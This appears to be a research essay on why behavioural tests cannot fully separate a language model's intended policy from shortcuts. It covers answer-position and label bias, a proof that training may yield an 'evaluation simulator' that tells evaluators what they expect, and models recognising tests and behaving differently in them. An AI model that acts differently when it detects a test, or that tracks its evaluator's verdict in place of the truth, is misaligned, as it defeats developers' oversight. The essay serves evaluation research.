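Moving the options works well on the clips question. Position is an obvious thing to suspect, putting 72 at C doesn't change the arithmetic, and the tester only has to change the key from A to C. More generally, a randomised test can separate a shortcut from the intended policy only under three conditions:

- Someone has thought of the confound.
- The tester can vary it while the task stays the same.
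- The tester still knows the right answer afterwards.

### Cues that shuffling leaves in place

Randomising the order of the options removes position as a clue, but any other difference between right and wrong options remains. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which examines shortcuts in medical questions with images, lists several. The right option may be much longer than the others, or name a more exact body part or stage of disease. Two options may differ by one important word, which suggests that one of them is right. A model that picks the longest option gets the same score whatever order the options are in.

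Wrong options can also have a recognisable style if a language model wrote them. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong options from different language models resembled one another but generally differed from those written by people.

In the always-A experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the wrong options, while the right answers came from GSM8K. The options are numbers, so they vary little in style, but they can still contain cues. In the clips question, 24, 96 and 144 are each one mistake away from 72. If most questions follow this pattern, a model might learn to pick the number that the others are variations on. Shuffled training would reward this shortcut, and the position-randomised test alone could not distinguish it from solving. The shortcut probably explains little of Llama 3.1-8B's high score after shuffled training, because the model solves GSM8K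 problems about as well without options.

One way to look for unsuspected cues is to hide the question and show a model only the options, as *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* did with legal questions. A model that beats chance must have found something useful in the options, but not necessarily a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling, which is closer to answering the question. To tell these apart, the toolkit has models guess the hidden question and uses another model to judge whether the guess matches.

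*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 180 reasoning texts that models wrote when they saw the answer options without the question. In some texts the models relied on shallow cues, but in others they recalled facts, eliminated false options or reconstructed the question. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers. An options-only test therefore shows that the options contain information, but not that a model relies on it when it can also read the question.

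Better wrong options reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues had a language model write new ones and told it to make them match the right answer in form and style. This helps with cues that someone has thought to mention in the instructions.

### Letter or place

The always-A experiment cannot show whether a model learned to choose the letter A or the first option, because A was always listed first. Swapping the answer texts in the career question did not distinguish the two rules either, because the letters stayed where they were.

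*PageRecall* notes that it cannot tell a preference for the letter D from a preference for the last place, because D stayed last in all its reordered questions. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* also acknowledges that moving the right answer through all four positions cannot separate the two preferences.

The difference matters when a test's options aren't lettered. A model that learned to write A may have no shortcut in a numbered list, while one that learned to choose the first option could do so in any list. Changing the labels would show which rule a model had learned.

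| Labels, in the order listed | Model that chooses the letter A | Model that chooses the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | first option | first option |
| D, C, B, A | last option | first option |
| B, A, D, C | second option | first option |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | no option has this label | first option |

A fuller test would randomly assign the four letters to the four positions for each question, and randomly position the right answer as well. A model that always follows the letter would then choose A every time and the first option a quarter of the time. A model that always follows position would choose the first option every time and A a quarter of the time. A model that followed the letter on 60% of questions and position on the other 40% would choose A 70% of the time and the first option 55% of the time.

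*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ran a similar test on models that answer questions about images, labelling the options ABCD, DCBA, 1234 or 4321. LLaVA-v1.5-13B preferred A in both lettered orders and 1 in both numbered orders, so its preference followed the label rather than the position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both label and position preferences. On legal questions, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* found that position mattered more, since new labels changed the strength of a preference for the last option but did not remove it.

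*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions rather than answer them. When the researchers removed the letters labelling the options, the models put the right answer first more often. So labels and positions can have separate effects, and their relative strength varies. None of these studies used always-A training, so they do not show whether models trained that way learned to choose the letter A or the first position. One reason to expect the letter is that the first training stage rewarded replies of a single letter.

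New labels can themselves affect a model's answers. The image models became much less accurate when the labels were numbers. *ABCD* (2026), which tested several sets of labels, warns that a label such as "X" may bias a model because people often use it to mark wrong answers. A test that changes the labels therefore also needs a shuffled control.

### When changing the cue changes the task

An option's position doesn't affect its meaning, but some cues do. *MedQA-MM* warns about words such as "always", "never" and "only", which often make a wrong option easy to spot. One model might reject the wrong option "Adults with asthma always wheeze" because it has learned to avoid every option that contains "always", and another because it has learned that some adults with asthma don't wheeze. If a tester deletes "always" to tell the two models apart, the statement becomes roughly true, and the question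 may then have two right answers.

The tester could instead write questions in which the option with "always" is right, for example "The angles of a flat triangle always add up to 180 degrees". If the model does worse on these questions, it may be relying on the cue, or the questions may be harder. A second model, trained on data without the cue, would help to separate these explanations, as the shuffled copy did for position. But building that training data requires the same kind of rewriting.

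### When nobody can mark the answers

In some tasks, people can correctly label the training examples but not the examples that would distinguish the policies. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels the training code. Suppose every label is right because the code is easy enough to check. The model can then earn full reward either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting the engineer's verdict.

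A model that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts the engineer's verdict will disagree when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The first would call the code faulty, and the second would approve it. Nobody can tell which model is right unless someone can find the fault.

Testers can plant faults to help distinguish a model that judges whether code is correct from one that predicts a reviewer's verdict. One engineer hides a fault in the code, and another reviews the code without knowing about it. If the reviewer misses the fault, the two models would give different answers, and the engineer who planted it knows which is right. But this only covers faults that people can think of planting. A model could also pass by predicting the verdict of the engineer who planted the fault, and it might still approve code with faults that neither engineer would notice.

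Theorem 5.2 in the same paper covers the general case. An agent is honest if it gives the answer it believes most likely. It is an evaluation simulator if it gives the answer that the evaluator believes most likely. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes on some other distribution.
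4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, so for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward for the truth with a reward for matching the evaluator. The two rewards have the same best policies in training but different best policies where the evaluator is wrong, so the result follows from Lemma 1.

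In this simplified setting, the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and the evaluator understands how the world works. The paper calls this last assumption overly optimistic. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make it harder to train for honest answers.

The theorem proves that there is a risk but does not estimate its size. A companion result, Theorem 5.1, reaches a definite conclusion, but it assumes a flawed reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict (an engineer might regularly approve one kind of fault, for example), then in almost all environments of a certain type, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. When every label is right, honest answers also earn the highest reward, so training may produce an honest agent,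 but neither the reward nor any test that people can mark would confirm it.

### Why another test does not end the problem

A model that passes a large position-randomised test doesn't always choose A, but it might still pick the number that the other options are variations on instead of solving the problem. A test with new wrong options could rule that out too. But a test shows only how the model behaves on the inputs it covers, so any conclusion about other inputs needs a further assumption.

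Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about its decisions in another. They assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of causes and effects, that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the first environment, and that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the internal model.

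In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two treatments. A second drug would hold every patient's blood pressure at a certain level, which 40% of the observed patients already have. The observer wants to know which treatment the agent would choose for patients on that drug. The table gives the percentage of good outcomes under two internal models the agent might have, calculated from the paper's equations.

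| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, under either internal model | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone on the second drug, under one internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, under the other | 80% | 40% |

Both internal models fit the observations perfectly, but they favour opposite treatments once everyone takes the drug.

Among the 40% of patients who already have the relevant blood pressure, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. This group contributes 20 percentage points to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. The observer has never seen the other 60% of patients at that blood pressure, so those patients could add anything from −60 to +60 points. Treatment 1's total advantage therefore lies between −40 and +80 points, and the observer cannot rule out either treatment as the better one.

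Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case like this one, another decision's known advantage must be larger than the share of cases never seen under the new condition. In always-A training, no question has its right answer at C, so the unseen share is 100% and the observer can learn nothing from behaviour in training about what the model will do when the answer is at C.

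Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make. But they also prove that if the agent knows that something has changed without knowing how, an observer cannot rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour is on record.

These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, but after always-A training that is in doubt. If the agent's goal could have any relation to the measured outcome, the observer again learns nothing about the new environment from the agent's behaviour. If the two are known to be partly linked, the observer can still learn something, but less. Suppose that whenever the measured outcome is good, there is at least a 90% chance that it is also good by the agent's own standard. The guaranteed minimum for treatment 1's advantage then falls from −40 to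 −64 points.

### When a model recognises a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Randomising cannot rule this out, because the model could recognise the randomised inputs as a test too. A model that solved problems in tests but chose A in ordinary use would pass a position-randomised test. Always-A training does not reward switching between the two in this way, but the possibility matters for tests of whether a model behaves safely.

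Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. The chance that a randomly chosen test record got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The study asked the models directly, so the results do not show how often they think about being tested during a task, or whether they act on it.

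The researchers also found that about 11% of the variation in scores for the real records depended on which model had produced them, mainly because of the model's style. They developed a correction for this confound, but a tester who hadn't looked for it could have ranked the models wrongly.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that changing the internal signals linked to recognising a test altered safety-related behaviour in earlier experiments, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising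 a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested in tests and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on a new model, does this and treats a higher rate in tests as a sign that the tests may be unrealistic. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method that takes the beginnings of real conversations, with personal details removed, and has a new model continue them. Models suspected a test about as often in these conversations as they did in real use. The method works best for testing ordinary behaviour, because real conversations may rarely include the situation a tester is worried about.

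### How far other evidence goes

The most direct response to these limits is to run many varied tests. Varying positions, labels, wrong options and subjects would catch a model that solves shuffled maths questions but still favours option A on MMLU. If the questions are a random sample of real use, the tester does not need to know what the confound is. With no failures on 300 such questions, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, provided that real use stays the same and someone can mark the answers. But a test of this size can easily miss rarer failures, since a model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 74% chance of passing all 300 questions.

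Comparing independently trained models, as D'Amour and colleagues did, can reveal a problem even without an answer key. If two models disagree about whether a piece of code is correct, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because models can share a shortcut. After always-A training, every run of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on roughly 72% to 80% of Mishra and colleagues' MMLU questions, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training.

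Varying the training data as well as the seed makes agreement more informative, but this is not always possible. In the code example, one might train two models on labels from engineers with different blind spots. But if the training code is easy enough for both engineers, their labels will be identical, and so will the two training sets.

A model's internal activity can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal that separates tests from real use. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and on prompts that mentioned an evaluator. Measuring activity along the direction of this difference separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance in all six models they studied.

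The signal barely predicted whether a response would show that the model had recognised a test. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no such recognition, and the signal's correlation with it stayed below 0.19. Yet when Heidari and colleagues shifted some models' activity towards the test side of this direction, those models generally mentioned being tested more often. A signal can therefore affect behaviour when researchers change it but still poorly predict individual responses.

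Signals inside a model can be ambiguous in the same way as rewards. Suppose researchers use the engineer's easy examples to look for a signal of correct code. The engineer would approve all the correct code in those examples, so the signal they find could represent either correctness or the engineer's approval. To tell which, they would need other evidence, such as planted faults or an understanding of how the model computes its verdict.

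Knowing how training generalises would address the problem most directly. If developers had good evidence that their method produces honest agents, Theorem 5.2 would no longer apply to that method. Brown and Young, for example, predicted the choices of small maze agents from the agents' training history, which suggests that such knowledge is possible.

Developers could train models to judge easy code and test them on harder code that experts can still check given enough time. If the models kept judging correctly as the code got harder, developers could reasonably expect them to judge correctly on code somewhat too hard for experts to check. That expectation would be stronger if a theory had predicted the results in advance for many kinds of model. But the evidence would still come from code that someone can check, and the two policies might behave differently only on code that nobody can.
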